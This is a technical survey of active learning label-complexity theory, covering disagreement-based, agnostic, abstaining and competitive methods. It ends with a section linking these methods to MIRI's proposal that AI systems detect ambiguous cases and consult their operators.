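The rows differ in whether certain sequences of questions can go on for ever. For thresholds on the real line, there is always another number between the largest known − and the smallest known +, so the next answer can be either label, whatever the earlier answers were. Hanneke and colleagues call such an endless sequence an infinite Littlestone tree. For thresholds on whole numbers, the sequence ends once one number is known to be + and the number just below it is known to be −.

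An infinite star tree has groups of one, two, three and more inputs, where each group is a star that is still possible after all earlier answers. Intervals have no infinite star tree. Once some input x is known to be +, only intervals containing x remain, and choosing one amounts to choosing two thresholds. The star number then drops from infinity to 4, so the groups can't keep growing. Lines in the plane do have an infinite star tree, so no method based on label requests can guarantee an exponential rate for them. The last row of the table contains classes with an even richer structure, in which each group of inputs can take every combination of labels.

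These results assume perfect labels. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) extends the results in the passive column to arbitrary noise, but does not cover active learning. Under such noise, thresholds on whole numbers have a rate just short of exponential, and excess error for the classes in the two middle rows falls slightly faster than 1/√n.

### Removing the disagreement coefficient from the noise term

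With arbitrary noise, the older bounds for active learning have a leading term of order θdν²/ε² and guarantee a saving only if θ is below 1/ν. In 2025 Hanneke removed the factor θ by proving that, for every class, the leading term of the best possible label complexity is of order dν²/ε², which is the passive leading term multiplied by a factor proportional to ν. This matches the lower bound of Beygelzimer and colleagues, so no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

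The case of two hypotheses shows where the factor ν comes from. If each errs on 5 per cent of inputs, they disagree on at most 10 per cent. As with A², sampling only where they disagree magnifies the difference between their error rates, so comparing them to within ε = 0.01 overall takes about 100 labels, instead of about 1,000 with random sampling from all inputs. With many hypotheses, each pair still disagrees on at most 10 per cent of inputs, but these regions may together cover the whole input space. A learner that requests labels wherever any two candidates disagree then loses the saving.

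The learner can avoid this if it is allowed to return a combination of two hypotheses, one for inputs in a region R and one for all other inputs. Such a combination can do at least as well as h*, because each hypothesis only has to be the best on its own inputs. The simplified procedure below builds R, ignoring estimation errors.

1. Start with R empty, and let g be the hypothesis with the fewest errors outside R.
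2. Look for a hypothesis f that disagrees with g on a share p of inputs outside R, where p is more than about ε, and has an error there at most p/2 higher than that of g.
3. If there is one, add the inputs on which f and g disagree to R, and go back to choosing g. If there is none, stop.

Where f and g disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Since f's error rate is at most p/2 higher than g's, the part that moves into R must include inputs with total probability at least p/4 on which g is wrong. Each addition therefore lowers the smallest error outside R by at least a quarter of the probability it adds. That error starts at ν and cannot go below zero, so the probability of R never exceeds 4ν. For ν = 0.05, R covers at most a fifth of the inputs, however large θ is.

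Inside R, the learner needs a precision of about ε/(4ν), which takes on the order of dν²/ε² labels. Outside R, every hypothesis that does nearly as well as g also agrees with it on all but about ε of the inputs. Comparisons between such similar hypotheses have little noise, and about d/ε random labels are enough. A real learner has to estimate the errors, so it would work in stages, with a target error that halves each time, and the last stage would account for most of the labels. The total is of the order of

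d · (ν²/ε² + 1/ε).

The learner still looks for disagreement, but now between pairs of good hypotheses. It concentrates its labels where two of them differ substantially, and the noise level limits how often that can happen. Outside R, it can also use the old rule of requesting labels only where the remaining good hypotheses differ, which reduces the 1/ε term when θ is small.

The next table gives the figures for ν = 0.05 per unit of VC dimension, without constants.

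| Excess error ε | Passive, (ν + ε)/ε² | Active, ν²/ε² + 1/ε | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 600 | 125 | 4.8 |
| 0.001 | 51,000 | 3,500 | 15 |
| 0.0001 | 5,010,000 | 260,000 | 19 |

The ratio approaches 1/ν = 20. For separators on the sphere in 100 dimensions at ε = 0.01, the older bound gave 50,000 labels and the new expression gives 12,500, compared with 60,000 for a passive learner. But the saving is at most twentyfold, so constants matter. In the simplified procedure, the factor 4 in the bound on R becomes 16 when squared, which would cancel most of the saving. The theorem establishes how the number of labels grows, but not how much a project with a particular budget would save.

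The theorem is compatible with the hard case of the empty interval because the two results concern different terms. In the hard case ν is zero, so the leading terms of both the active and the passive bounds vanish, leaving only the search for a rare +, which takes about 1/ε labels either way. Agnostic algorithms must also handle the realizable case, so none can avoid this search, and for any class the lower-order part of the bound must be at least of order min(s, 1/ε). When ν is fixed and ε becomes small, the search still takes about 1/ε labels, but a passive learner's noise term grows like ν/ε², and the active learner saves labels on that term.

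The theorem's usefulness therefore depends on the size of ν relative to ε. For intervals with ν = 0.1 per cent and ε = 1 per cent, a passive learner needs about 220 labels, and an active learner still needs on the order of 100 to find a short interval. At ν = 5 per cent and the same ε, the passive learner needs 1,200 labels and the active learner 250. The active learner's noise term exceeds its search term only when ε falls below ν², which is 0.25 per cent when ν = 5 per cent.

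Labels can be deterministic, meaning that the same input always receives the same label, even when no hypothesis in the class fits them all. One request then settles an input's label. The lower bound of order ν²/ε² from the earlier example of ten uncertain inputs no longer applies to those inputs, because it came from having to ask about each one many times. If two hypotheses differ on only 30 inputs, 30 requests decide which is better, however small ε is. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) gives new bounds for passive learning in this setting and lists active learning as an open direction, where the advantage over passive learning may be large.

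## Asking about less than the whole region

Worst-case bounds describe problems on which every learner needs many labels. On other problems a few well-chosen labels would be enough, but CAL still asks for many because it requests a label for any input in the region of disagreement, no matter how many hypotheses are on each side. If a million hypotheses survive and only one labels an input +, CAL requests the label, just as it would if half a million did.

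*A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (Price and Zhou, 2023) gives an example in which this takes far more labels than necessary. It has 1,024 numbered hypotheses and 1,034 equally likely inputs. Each hypothesis labels one of the first 1,024 inputs + and the rest of them −, with a different + input for each hypothesis. On the other ten inputs, its labels are the binary digits of its number. Requesting the labels of those ten inputs identifies the correct hypothesis. But at least two hypotheses disagree about each input, so CAL requests labels in the order the inputs arrive, and most of those labels eliminate a single hypothesis. On average, the first label that eliminates more than one is the 86th.

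To tell such inputs apart, Price and Zhou give every hypothesis a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. For each input x, they total the weights of the hypotheses that label it + and of those that label it −, and define r(x) as the smaller total. With equal weights, r(x) is 1/1,024 for an input that only one hypothesis labels + and 1/2 for a binary digit. CAL requests a label whenever r(x) is above zero.

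### Querying where a slightly fallible predictor abstains

A learner that aims for an error of 1 per cent can be wrong about a few inputs, so it need not resolve every disagreement among the candidates. Zhang and Chaudhuri's 2014 paper *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning* uses this allowance to decide which labels to request. A perfect selective classifier must never contradict a candidate that might be right, so it abstains on the whole region of disagreement. Zhang and Chaudhuri let their predictor contradict each candidate on up to a small share η of the inputs, and their learner requests labels only where this predictor abstains.

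For each unlabelled example zᵢ in a batch of m, the predictor chooses a probability aᵢ of answering +, a probability bᵢ of answering − and a probability cᵢ of abstaining. It makes the sum of the cᵢ as small as possible, subject to a condition for every candidate h:

(sum of bᵢ where h(zᵢ) = +) + (sum of aᵢ where h(zᵢ) = −) ≤ ηm.

The left-hand side is the expected number of answers that contradict h. The objective and constraints are linear in the unknown probabilities, so a linear program finds the best ones. With η = 0, the predictor has to abstain wherever two candidates disagree. In the realizable case, no predictor with the same guarantee for η abstains less often.

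Suppose there are 100 equally likely inputs. The candidates are the all-negative rule and, for each input, a rule that gives + to that input alone, so the region of disagreement contains all 100 inputs. If η is 1 per cent, the predictor never abstains, because answering − everywhere contradicts each candidate on at most one input. If η is half a per cent, it abstains half of the time on each input.

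The learner works in rounds, halving its target error ε each time. A round has three steps:

1. The learner draws a fresh batch of unlabelled examples and runs the predictor on it with η = ε/64.
2. It picks examples at random, in proportion to their abstention probabilities, and requests their labels.
3. Without noise, it discards every candidate that contradicts a label. With noise, it doubles the number of labels until its confidence bounds are tight enough, and then discards the candidates that are clearly worse than the best one.

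Where the predictor answers, each candidate contradicts it on at most a share η of the inputs, so any two candidates differ there on at most 2η. Nearly all their disagreement is therefore where the predictor abstains. If it abstains on a share φ of the inputs, the learner only needs an error of order ε/φ on those inputs, which takes about dφ/ε labels in the realizable case. CAL's label count has the same form, with the probability of the whole region of disagreement in place of φ.

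To turn this into a label bound, let φ(r, η) be the lowest abstention rate of a predictor that contradicts each hypothesis in the ball B(h*, r) on at most a fraction η of inputs. The disagreement coefficient θ is the largest value of φ(r, 0)/r. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove a bound that replaces θ with the largest value of φ(r, r/256)/r over the target errors of the successive rounds. Allowing more contradictions never raises the lowest abstention rate, so the new quantity is never larger than θ. With noise, the radius is 2ν + ε instead of ε.

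### Linear separators and the margin

For flat separators through the centre of a sphere, the region of disagreement of a ball of radius r is a band that extends about πr on either side of the true boundary. Only a separator tilted almost exactly towards an input at the edge of this band misclassifies that input. When the dimension d is large, each separator in the ball makes nearly all its mistakes much closer to the boundary, within a few multiples of r/√d.

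In 100 dimensions, the predictor can therefore answer outside a band about a quarter as wide as the full one and still disagree with each separator in the ball on only about r/256 of the inputs. For small r, the narrower band contains about 6.5r of the inputs in any large number of dimensions, while the full band contains 2.5r√d, which is 25r in 100 dimensions and 250r in 10,000. In ten dimensions, where θ is 7.3, narrowing the band gains almost nothing.

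The number of labels thus grows like d instead of d√d, ignoring logarithmic factors. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove this for all isotropic log-concave distributions, such as the standard Gaussian. These distributions have the same spread in every direction and a density whose logarithm is concave. The factor of √d also disappears from the bound for noisy labels.

For these separators, the predictor abstains close to the current boundary, so requesting labels there is margin-based querying, which Balcan, Broder and Zhang analysed in 2007. It reaches the same label counts, but according to Zhang's *Active Learning with Connections to Confidence-rated Prediction*, the analysis covers only separators through the origin with isotropic log-concave inputs. A learner that requests labels only near its current boundary can miss a separate clump of data, as in Dasgupta's example, but a log-concave density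 has a single peak and so no separate clumps. The margin-based algorithms also need to know the noise level in advance, while Zhang and Chaudhuri's algorithm does not.

The confidence-rated method makes no assumption about the input distribution, but it uses far more unlabelled data and computation than CAL. A single batch has on the order of d/ε² examples, whereas CAL examines about d/ε in total. The linear program has one constraint for each distinct way a candidate can label the batch. With the constants in the proof, a round with a target error of 0.01 uses more than a trillion unlabelled examples per unit of VC dimension.

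### Staying close to the best possible number of requests

A learner can make fewer requests than CAL and still make many, so Price and Zhou compare theirs with the best possible learner for the same problem. Let m* be the smallest number of requests with which some learner can solve the problem for a given class and input distribution, whatever the labels turn out to be. Up to constant factors in the noise and the target error, their learner needs at most on the order of m* ln N requests, leaving out the dependence on δ. N is the smallest number of hypotheses needed for every rule in the class to be within distance ν of at least one of them.

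Hanneke and Yang's bounds are also close to optimal, but that is for the worst distribution of inputs. In the binary-digit example, the worst distribution would leave out the ten informative inputs. A learner with access to those inputs should use them.

The argument is simplest without noise. That version goes back to a greedy method that Dasgupta analysed in 2004. Suppose all surviving hypotheses have equal weight, and some learner can identify the correct one 90 per cent of the time with m label requests.

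1. If every answer to that learner agrees with the weighted majority, its m requests eliminate at most a share m · r(x*) of the hypotheses, where x* is the input with the largest r(x).
2. If this share were tiny, too many hypotheses would remain for the learner to succeed so often. So r(x*) must be at least 1/(10m).
3. Requesting the label of x* therefore eliminates at least a share 1/(10m) of the survivors, whichever label comes back.
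4. After about 10m ln|H| such requests, only the correct hypothesis is left.

For the 1,024 hypotheses, m is 10 and the bound is about 690 requests. The greedy learner makes only ten, because each binary digit eliminates half of the remaining hypotheses.

Noise breaks this method in two ways. A single wrong label would eliminate the best hypothesis, so Price and Zhou's learner only multiplies the weight of each hypothesis that contradicts a label by about 0.82. An adversary could also put the wrong labels on the inputs with the largest r(x), so the learner chooses at random among all inputs whose r(x) exceeds a cut-off τ. If those inputs make up a tenth of the data and the best hypothesis errs on 1 per cent of all inputs, at most 10 per cent of the answers contradict it. With a cut-off of zero, the learner would sample from the whole region of disagreement.

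Hypotheses that start with very little weight remain a problem. Suppose h₁ has weight 0.9, h₂ has nearly 0.1, and h₃, the best of the three, has one millionth. The learner requests labels where h₁ and h₂ disagree, and h₁ may always be right there while h₃ is sometimes wrong. The weight of h₃ then falls relative to h₁, but the learner is still making progress because h₂ loses weight much faster. Once h₂ is negligible, the learner will turn to the inputs that separate h₁ from h₃. To solve this problem, Price and Zhou halve the weight of any dominant cluster when choosing inputs. In their proof, they count h₃ gaining weight relative to the other hypotheses outside the cluster as progress.

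No efficient method is likely to do much better than the factor ln N. Price and Zhou prove that, even if every label is correct, it is NP-hard to guarantee a number of requests within a factor of c ln|H| of the fewest possible, for some constant c. They derive this from the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every item. The same problem arises when a learner has to confirm an all-negative rule, because it must find the fewest inputs such that each rival hypothesis gives + to at least one of them.

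Unlike CAL, the learner must know the input distribution exactly and be able to request the label of any input. It also tolerates only a little noise, since the target error must be at least a constant multiple of ν. Its running time is polynomial in the number of hypotheses, which rules out large classes. Ten weights with 100 possible values each already give 10²⁰ hypotheses. For thresholds, where CAL was already close to optimal, the general bound is of order log²(1/ε), and Price and Zhou need a separate argument to reduce it to about log(1/ε) · log log(1/ε).

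### Predicting probabilities

A logistic regression model with parameter vector w gives an input x the probability 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)) of being a +. Two such models give slightly different probabilities for almost every input, so there is no obvious region of disagreement to query. Zhou, Price and Nguyen (2025), in *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression*, replace r(x) with the average divergence between each model's probability and the weighted mean of all of them. The learner requests the label of the input where this average is largest, then multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the returned label.

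One label per input is not always enough. Suppose the correct model predicts a positive label with probability 50 per cent, and nearly all the weight is split evenly between a model that predicts 0 per cent and one that predicts 100 per cent. The weighted mean prediction is also 50 per cent, so a single label gives the correct model no expected advantage over the mixture. Two independent labels for the same input differ half the time, and when they do, both wrong models are ruled out. The full algorithm therefore requests every label twice.

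Its label complexity is at most of order d² times a power of m*, up to logarithmic factors, and can be exponentially smaller than that of passive learning. For example, if the probability of a + label rises steeply somewhere along N evenly spaced inputs, an active learner can find the rise with about log N label requests, up to a small factor, while a passive learner needs on the order of N. However, the power of m* in the proof is 32, so the theorem does not give a realistic estimate of label counts. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that the true dependence on m* is quadratic or linear. They also assume that some model in the class gives the exact probabilities and that repeated requests for the same input return independent answers, which would not hold for a person who remembers their first answer.

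Their experiments used a simpler version, which requests each label once and has no such guarantee. The next table gives the number of labels each method needed to reach a set accuracy on the training data. The synthetic data had 100 features. The Musk data describe each molecule by 166 features, which the model uses to predict whether the molecule is a musk.

| Data | Accuracy | Zhou and colleagues | ACED | Random order | Leverage scores |
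|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 82.5% | 601 | 889 | 961 | 1,024 |
| Musk | 92.5% | 249 | 762 | 676 | 656 |

ACED is an earlier active learner with a proven label bound, and the last column shows a method that favours inputs with unusual features. The saving over random order, measured at a single accuracy level on each data set, is 37 per cent on the synthetic data and 63 per cent on Musk. On Musk, ACED needed more labels than random order did, despite its proven bound.

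### Inputs whose labels are nearly coin flips

All of these methods reduce the number of labels requested for inputs on which a large majority of the hypotheses agree. Noise can waste labels even where the hypotheses are evenly split. If an input's label is + half of the time, hypotheses that predict + and hypotheses that predict − make about equally many mistakes there, so its labels don't help the learner choose between them. The input stays in the region of disagreement, and the learner keeps requesting its label.

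A problem with a single input shows how many labels this can take. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, use it to restate a lower bound of Kääriäinen's. The input's label is + with probability either 0.51 or 0.49, and the class contains only the rules "always +" and "always −". One rule errs 49 per cent of the time and the other 51 per cent. With ε = 0.01, the worse rule's excess error of 0.02 is too large, so the learner has to find out which label is more common.

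Taking the majority of n labels gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time only when n reaches about 6,800. If the probabilities are 0.501 and 0.499 and ε is 0.001, n must be about 680,000. In general the learner needs on the order of 1/ε² labels. Because there is only one input to ask about, an active learner does no better than a passive one.

Now let the learner return a classifier that may abstain, and charge it slightly less than one half for doing so. This charge defines Chow's error:

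P(the classifier answers and is wrong) + (1/2 − γ) · P(it abstains),

where γ is a small positive number such as 0.01. A random guess is wrong half of the time, so abstaining costs marginally less than guessing. In the one-input problem with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, a classifier that always abstains has a Chow's error of 0.49, which equals the error of the better rule. The learner has met its target without requesting a single label.

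The learner is compared with the best rule in the class that always answers. Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, note that the saving in labels would vanish if the learner had to match the best classifier that may abstain. It would then have to decide whether abstaining has a lower expected loss than answering, for example by telling a probability of 0.49 − 2ε from one of 0.49 + 2ε, which again takes about 1/ε² labels.

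### Exponential savings without a noise condition

Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy extend the idea from one input to arbitrary classes and distributions. Their learner works in batches that double in size, requesting labels and dropping candidates as other agnostic disagreement-based methods do. After each batch, it checks D, the largest share of inputs on which any two remaining candidates disagree. If D is large compared with the uncertainty of the estimates, the learner stops and combines two candidates, f and g, into a classifier that answers where they agree and abstains where they differ.

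On the inputs where f and g disagree, exactly one of them is wrong each time. Their average error there is therefore one half, while abstaining costs 1/2 − γ. For any labels whatever,

Chow's error of the combination = (err(f) + err(g))/2 − γD.

If both candidates err on 20 per cent of inputs, D is 10 per cent and γ is 0.01, the combination has a Chow's error of 19.9 per cent. This is lower than either candidate's error, although the learner has not found out which of them is better.

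The same formula determines how many labels the learner needs. After n examples, a comparison of f with g is uncertain by about √(Dd/n), leaving out logarithms. The gain γD exceeds this once D is larger than about d/(γ²n), and then the learner can stop. Otherwise all candidates lie within about d/(γ²n) of each other, so the region of disagreement has probability at most θ times that, and the next 2n examples lead to about 2θd/γ² requests. As in the analysis of CAL, n cancels. Over all rounds, the label complexity is of order

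θ · (d/γ²) · log²(d/(γε)),

where the cut-off for θ is ε/γ. For classes and distributions with a bounded θ this is an exponential saving, with no condition on the noise and no need for the class to contain the best possible rule.

The factor 1/γ² can outweigh the saving in labels. For thresholds with γ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the expression gives about 2.7 million labels, compared with 1 million for 1/ε². At ε = 0.0001, the figures are 3.8 million and 100 million. If γ is 0.1, so that an abstention counts as 0.4 of an error, the expression gives about 17,000 labels at ε = 0.001. A project that can hand difficult cases to someone else on those terms has far more to gain than one that abstains only to obtain the bound.

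The learner seldom abstains when the noise is mild. Under Massart noise, if some rule in the class gives every input its more likely label, the learner abstains on at most 4ε/(1 − 2q) of inputs, provided γ is at most (1 − 2q)/4. For q = 0.25 and ε = 0.01, that is 8 per cent. If the class has no such rule and the learner cannot abstain, Massart noise alone does not guarantee that active learning needs fewer labels. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy show that an exponential reduction in labels for every input distribution then requires a finite star number and a finite limit on how many inputs any two rules can disagree about. Even thresholds don't meet the second requirement, because any two of them disagree on infinitely many numbers.

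### An efficient version that abstains only on hard inputs

Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's learner needs an exact empirical risk minimiser and a test for the region of disagreement, so it is no easier to run than the agnostic methods it builds on. Zhu and Nowak get around this with least-squares regression, as COAL does. Their class consists of functions that predict the probability of a +. The learner keeps every function that fits the past labels nearly as well as the best one, and for each new input it computes the lowest and highest probabilities that these functions predict. With γ = 0.1, inputs are treated as follows:

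| Predicted probability of + | Does the learner request the label? | What the classifier does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 to 0.85 | No, the range excludes one half | Answers + |
| 0.43 to 0.58 | No, the range lies within 0.4 to 0.6 | Abstains |
| 0.42 to 0.70 | Yes | Answers as the best-fitting function does |

A learner that requests every uncertain label would keep requesting labels for the input in the second row, because that input's two labels are equally likely and its range will always contain one half. Zhu and Nowak's learner requests a label only if the range is wider than γ, and each such label helps narrow the ranges. Zhu and Nowak bound the number of requests using a disagreement coefficient for real-valued functions, which is at most d for linear functions of d features, whatever the input distribution. The classical θ for linear separators has no bound that holds for every input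 distribution.

For linear functions of ten features, with ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, the method takes on the order of 100,000 least-squares fits, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. An ordinary computer can do that many, unlike the 10¹⁵ fits in the analysis of COAL.

As long as the confidence ranges hold, the classifier abstains only on inputs whose probability of a + label is within γ of one half. Zhu and Nowak call this proper abstention. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's bound also allows a few abstentions on easy inputs, and handling those would be unnecessary work.

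Zhu and Nowak also prove that requesting every uncertain label can waste labels even if the coin flips do no harm. For any sufficiently large budget of B labels, there is a problem on which every learner that requests all uncertain labels has an expected excess error of at least order 1/B, because it spends too many requests on inputs where both answers are equally good. Their learner reaches error ε on the same problem with about 1/γ² labels, up to logarithmic factors. For a finite set of functions, a variant can reach error ε with a number of labels that does not depend on ε, if a further measure of the set's complexity is bounded.

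The 1/ε² lower bound still holds for a classifier that must always answer. If a classifier that abstains is made to flip a coin instead, its ordinary excess error can exceed the Chow's excess error it had before by γ times the share of inputs on which it abstained. When every label is nearly a coin flip, that share can be close to one, so γ must be about ε to keep the added error below ε, and the factor 1/γ² in the label bound becomes 1/ε² again.

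To be efficient, the method assumes that some function in the class gives the exact probability of a + for every input. CAL's assumption of a perfect hypothesis is stricter, since it makes every such probability 0 or 1. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's learner needs neither assumption. Zhu and Nowak relax their assumption to allow a function that is off by at most ε everywhere, which makes the error bound larger. Zhu later extended the approach to neural networks by balancing how closely a network of a given size can approximate the true probabilities against how many labels it takes to train it.

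## An operator as the labeller

When a classifier abstains, someone else has to decide the case. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI, give that role to the system's operator. One of the paper's eight research problems, inductive ambiguity identification, is to build a system that recognises when its training data do not settle how to treat a new case and consults its operator only then.

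Nobody can write down everything people want from a powerful system, so the system has to learn it from examples, which always leave some cases open. Taylor and colleagues want a guarantee that after a certain period the system makes no significant mistakes. That rules out conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels for each input. The set includes the right label about 95 per cent of the time, so it would omit the right label about 50,000 times in a million decisions.

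They say the disagreement coefficient used in active learning resembles a notion of "local ambiguity" because it measures how much the rules close to the correct one still disagree, and they credit it with improving bounds on the number of labels needed. But they object that results in active learning usually assume either a very simple hypothesis class or test examples drawn independently from a distribution the learner could already sample in training. They consider both assumptions "far too strong" for systems that will meet situations unlike their training data.

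### A classifier that learned the weather

Taylor and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story from a 1992 work by Dreyfus and Dreyfus. The US Army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it did suspiciously well. Every picture of a Soviet tank was taken on a sunny day and every picture of an American tank on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. The story is historically doubtful. Taylor and colleagues call it a parable, and in another common version the network looks for tanks hidden in a forest. They also repeat a similar account from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory prepared microscope slides of different kinds of bugs on different days. A classifier there told the bugs apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

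Suppose a picture has only two features, the type of tank and whether the sun is shining. The training data contain Soviet tanks in sunshine and American tanks under cloud. Four rules fit these data, and they differ only on the two combinations that the data lack:

| Rule for answering "Soviet" | Soviet tank under cloud | American tank in sunshine |
|---|---|---|
| The tank is Soviet | Soviet | American |
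| The sun is shining | American | Soviet |
| Both | American | American |
| Either | Soviet | Soviet |

The region of disagreement consists of the two unseen combinations. Whichever label the operator gives one of them, two rules remain, and the label for the other determines which is right. A system that follows CAL's rule, requesting a label only where surviving hypotheses disagree, therefore consults its operator twice and makes no mistakes.

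The disagreement coefficient θ, however, does not reflect this ambiguity. If only the two combinations in the training data have positive probability, all four rules are at distance zero from one another, the region of disagreement has probability zero, and θ is 0. A learner then meets its guarantee by returning any surviving rule, including the sunlight rule. If all four combinations later become equally common, the sunlight rule is wrong half of the time, and θ is 2.

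So the system must keep all the surviving rules after training and check every new case against them. If the correct rule is in the class, CAL's inferred labels are correct for any inputs in any order, and the input distribution affects only the number of questions it asks. Learners that save labels by tolerating a little disagreement lose this guarantee. Zhang and Chaudhuri's predictor, for example, may contradict each candidate rule on a small share of inputs. Cloudy Soviet tanks make up none of the training distribution, so the predictor could label them either way without asking the operator.

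### Finding an edge or noticing a rival concept

Yudkowsky has objected that finding the exact boundary of a concept with few questions may be a different problem from noticing that the training data fit more than one concept. Brightness is a very simple feature, so a system would probably learn it first. It might then show its operator random patterns of medium brightness to find the boundary. The operator, not understanding what was happening, would answer that these are not tanks, and the system would conclude that only very bright pictures show tanks.

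The tank example shows when this happens. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 100, every American tank in the training data is below 30, every Soviet tank is above 70, and the class contains only brightness thresholds. The region of disagreement is then the range from 30 to 70. The system requests labels only for pictures in that range, so it never requests one for an American tank in full sun, which every remaining rule labels Soviet. The answers it receives won't reveal the problem either, since CAL always has some rule left that fits them.

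If the class also contains the rule based on tank type, every sunlit American tank falls in the region of disagreement. A correct label for one of them eliminates all the brightness thresholds. So the disagreement rule can select examples that distinguish a rival concept, but only if the rival is in the class.

Even then, the method for choosing questions can delay the important one. Suppose 64 brightness thresholds and the type rule survive, all with equal weight, and the learner prefers questions that split the rules evenly. Only one rule in 65 gives the right answer about a sunlit American tank, so that question ranks low, and the learner first asks five or six questions about pictures of medium brightness. CAL would ask about a sunlit American tank as soon as such a picture arrived. If the type rule had half of the total weight and the thresholds shared the rest, the learner would ask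 about the sunlit American tank first.

This treats 64 thresholds as one idea, and the theory does not determine which rules belong together. Taylor and colleagues describe a similar difficulty for Bayesian classifiers, which keep a probability for every setting of their variables. If one variable represents how much the light matters, the classifier becomes uncertain about exactly the pictures it should. But Taylor and colleagues say that having the right variables is quite difficult in practice.

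### Trivial questions before important ones

Nate Soares, who worked on the same problem at MIRI, worried that a system learning human values might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and not ask whether people need to have brains until long after the programmers had lost interest. The data could leave all three questions open in the same way, because none of these features varied among the approved outcomes.

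Suppose 20 features had the same value in every approved outcome, and the class contains a rule for every possible set of features that must keep their values. That makes 2²⁰ rules, so no learner can always find the right one with fewer than 20 yes-or-no answers. Twenty questions are enough if each shows an outcome with a different single feature changed. The label complexity is 20 whatever the order of the questions. But if the order is random and the operator gives up after five, there is a one in four chance that the question about brains has been asked.

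Label complexity ignores the order because the theory counts all mistakes as equally bad. Research on reward learning comes closer to Soares's concern. In reward learning, a system infers a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, from a person's choices between pairs of behaviours. The usual method is to ask the question expected to most reduce uncertainty about the reward function's parameters. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, consider this wasteful because many different parameter values lead to the same behaviour.

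In their method, the designer chooses a measure of how alike two reward functions are, such as whether they rank a set of behaviours in the same way. The learner then asks the question whose answer it expects will leave the plausible reward functions most alike. If the measure is ranking, it doesn't ask about differences that don't affect the ranking. In tests on a synthetic problem, a simulated assistive robot and texts from Reddit, the method did up to 85 per cent better than the usual one at learning rewards that carry over to new settings. A program gave the answers, and about 95 per cent of them agreed with the true reward.

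The result depends on the behaviours the designer includes. If none of them involves people without brains, the method treats two reward functions that differ only on that point as identical, and the operator never gets a question about it. The method can therefore drop a vital question about a rare case along with the questions about wind.

*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) gives some evidence that a learner trying to reduce uncertainty can ask the wrong questions. In simulation, a learner that asked random questions needed 958 of them to predict preferences with 10 per cent error. The usual uncertainty-reducing method needed 563, and a method that looked for improvement near unresolved preferences needed 413. The suggested explanation is that the uncertainty-reducing method can favour parts of the problem where data are sparse and the surviving models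 extrapolate in different directions, even though those parts may have little to do with the choices the system will face.

### Inputs that react to the system

The bounds on label counts assume that examples come independently from one fixed distribution. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, the Soviet army learns about the classifier and starts disguising its tanks as American ones. Spammers likewise change their messages in response to spam filters. In both cases the inputs depend on the system's own behaviour, so the bounds no longer apply.

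"Knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008, drops the assumption of random examples. Taylor explains it as a game in a talk on the proposal, published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*:

1. The game begins with the choice of a true model from the hypothesis class. It gives each input a probability of being labelled +.
2. Inputs arrive one at a time, in any order.
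3. For each input, the learner either states the probability or says that it doesn't know. If a stated probability is wrong by more than ε, the learner loses.
4. If the learner says that it doesn't know, it sees a label drawn with the true probability.

The learner has to avoid losing, but it also can't say "I don't know" too often. It states a probability only when all the models that have done well so far agree to within ε. With noise-free labels this is CAL's rule, so CAL can play the game too. As with CAL, inputs that arrive in an unfavourable order can make the learner ask about every one.

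Noise increases the number of labels needed, because the learner must estimate a probability instead of receiving a correct label. For a single input whose probability could be anything, estimating it to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 100 labels. An operator would have to judge the same case independently about 100 times.

Efficient KWIK learners exist only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and linear rules with few features. They also need the true model to be in the class. Taylor and colleagues mention an agnostic version by Szita and Szepesvári that relaxes this second requirement, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of features, even for linear rules.

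### When the class or the operator is wrong

As Taylor points out in the talk, a system's hypotheses have to fit inside the system, so none of them is likely to describe the whole world correctly. The agnostic guarantee is only that the learned rule will do nearly as well as the best rule in the class. A system with this guarantee does not ask the operator for a label where all its remaining rules make the same mistake. This may be acceptable for sorting web pages, but it conflicts with the aim of no significant mistakes. Taylor and colleagues want a learner that detects patterns none of its hypotheses can model and flags its predictions about them.

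MIRI has explored a weaker assumption, which Taylor calls a grain of truth. The system's initial probability distribution over possible rules must give each rule at least 1/k of its probability under the true distribution. With k = 1,000, a rule with a true probability of 10 per cent must get at least 0.01 per cent. According to the talk, early results suggested that a system could do well under this assumption while avoiding catastrophic behaviour in some settings.

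The operator can also be wrong, and how often depends on which pictures the system sends for labelling. Suppose an operator mislabels 5 per cent of all pictures, and all the mistakes fall among the 10 per cent that show half-hidden tanks. A check on random pictures finds a 5 per cent error rate. Once the system has settled the easy cases, it sends only pictures of half-hidden tanks, and half of the labels it gets back are wrong. The mild noise conditions that keep label counts low do not hold for these pictures.

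Agnostic methods can cope with errors that depend on the input, but they need many more labels. They also assume that the chance of an error on a given input does not depend on what the system has asked before. An operator may break this assumption by getting tired after 200 similar pictures, or by suspecting a trick because the system normally asks only about strange cases. The best hypothesis is by definition the one that agrees most often with the operator's labels, so if the operator always mislabels one kind of input, the system can learn the mistake and stop asking about it.

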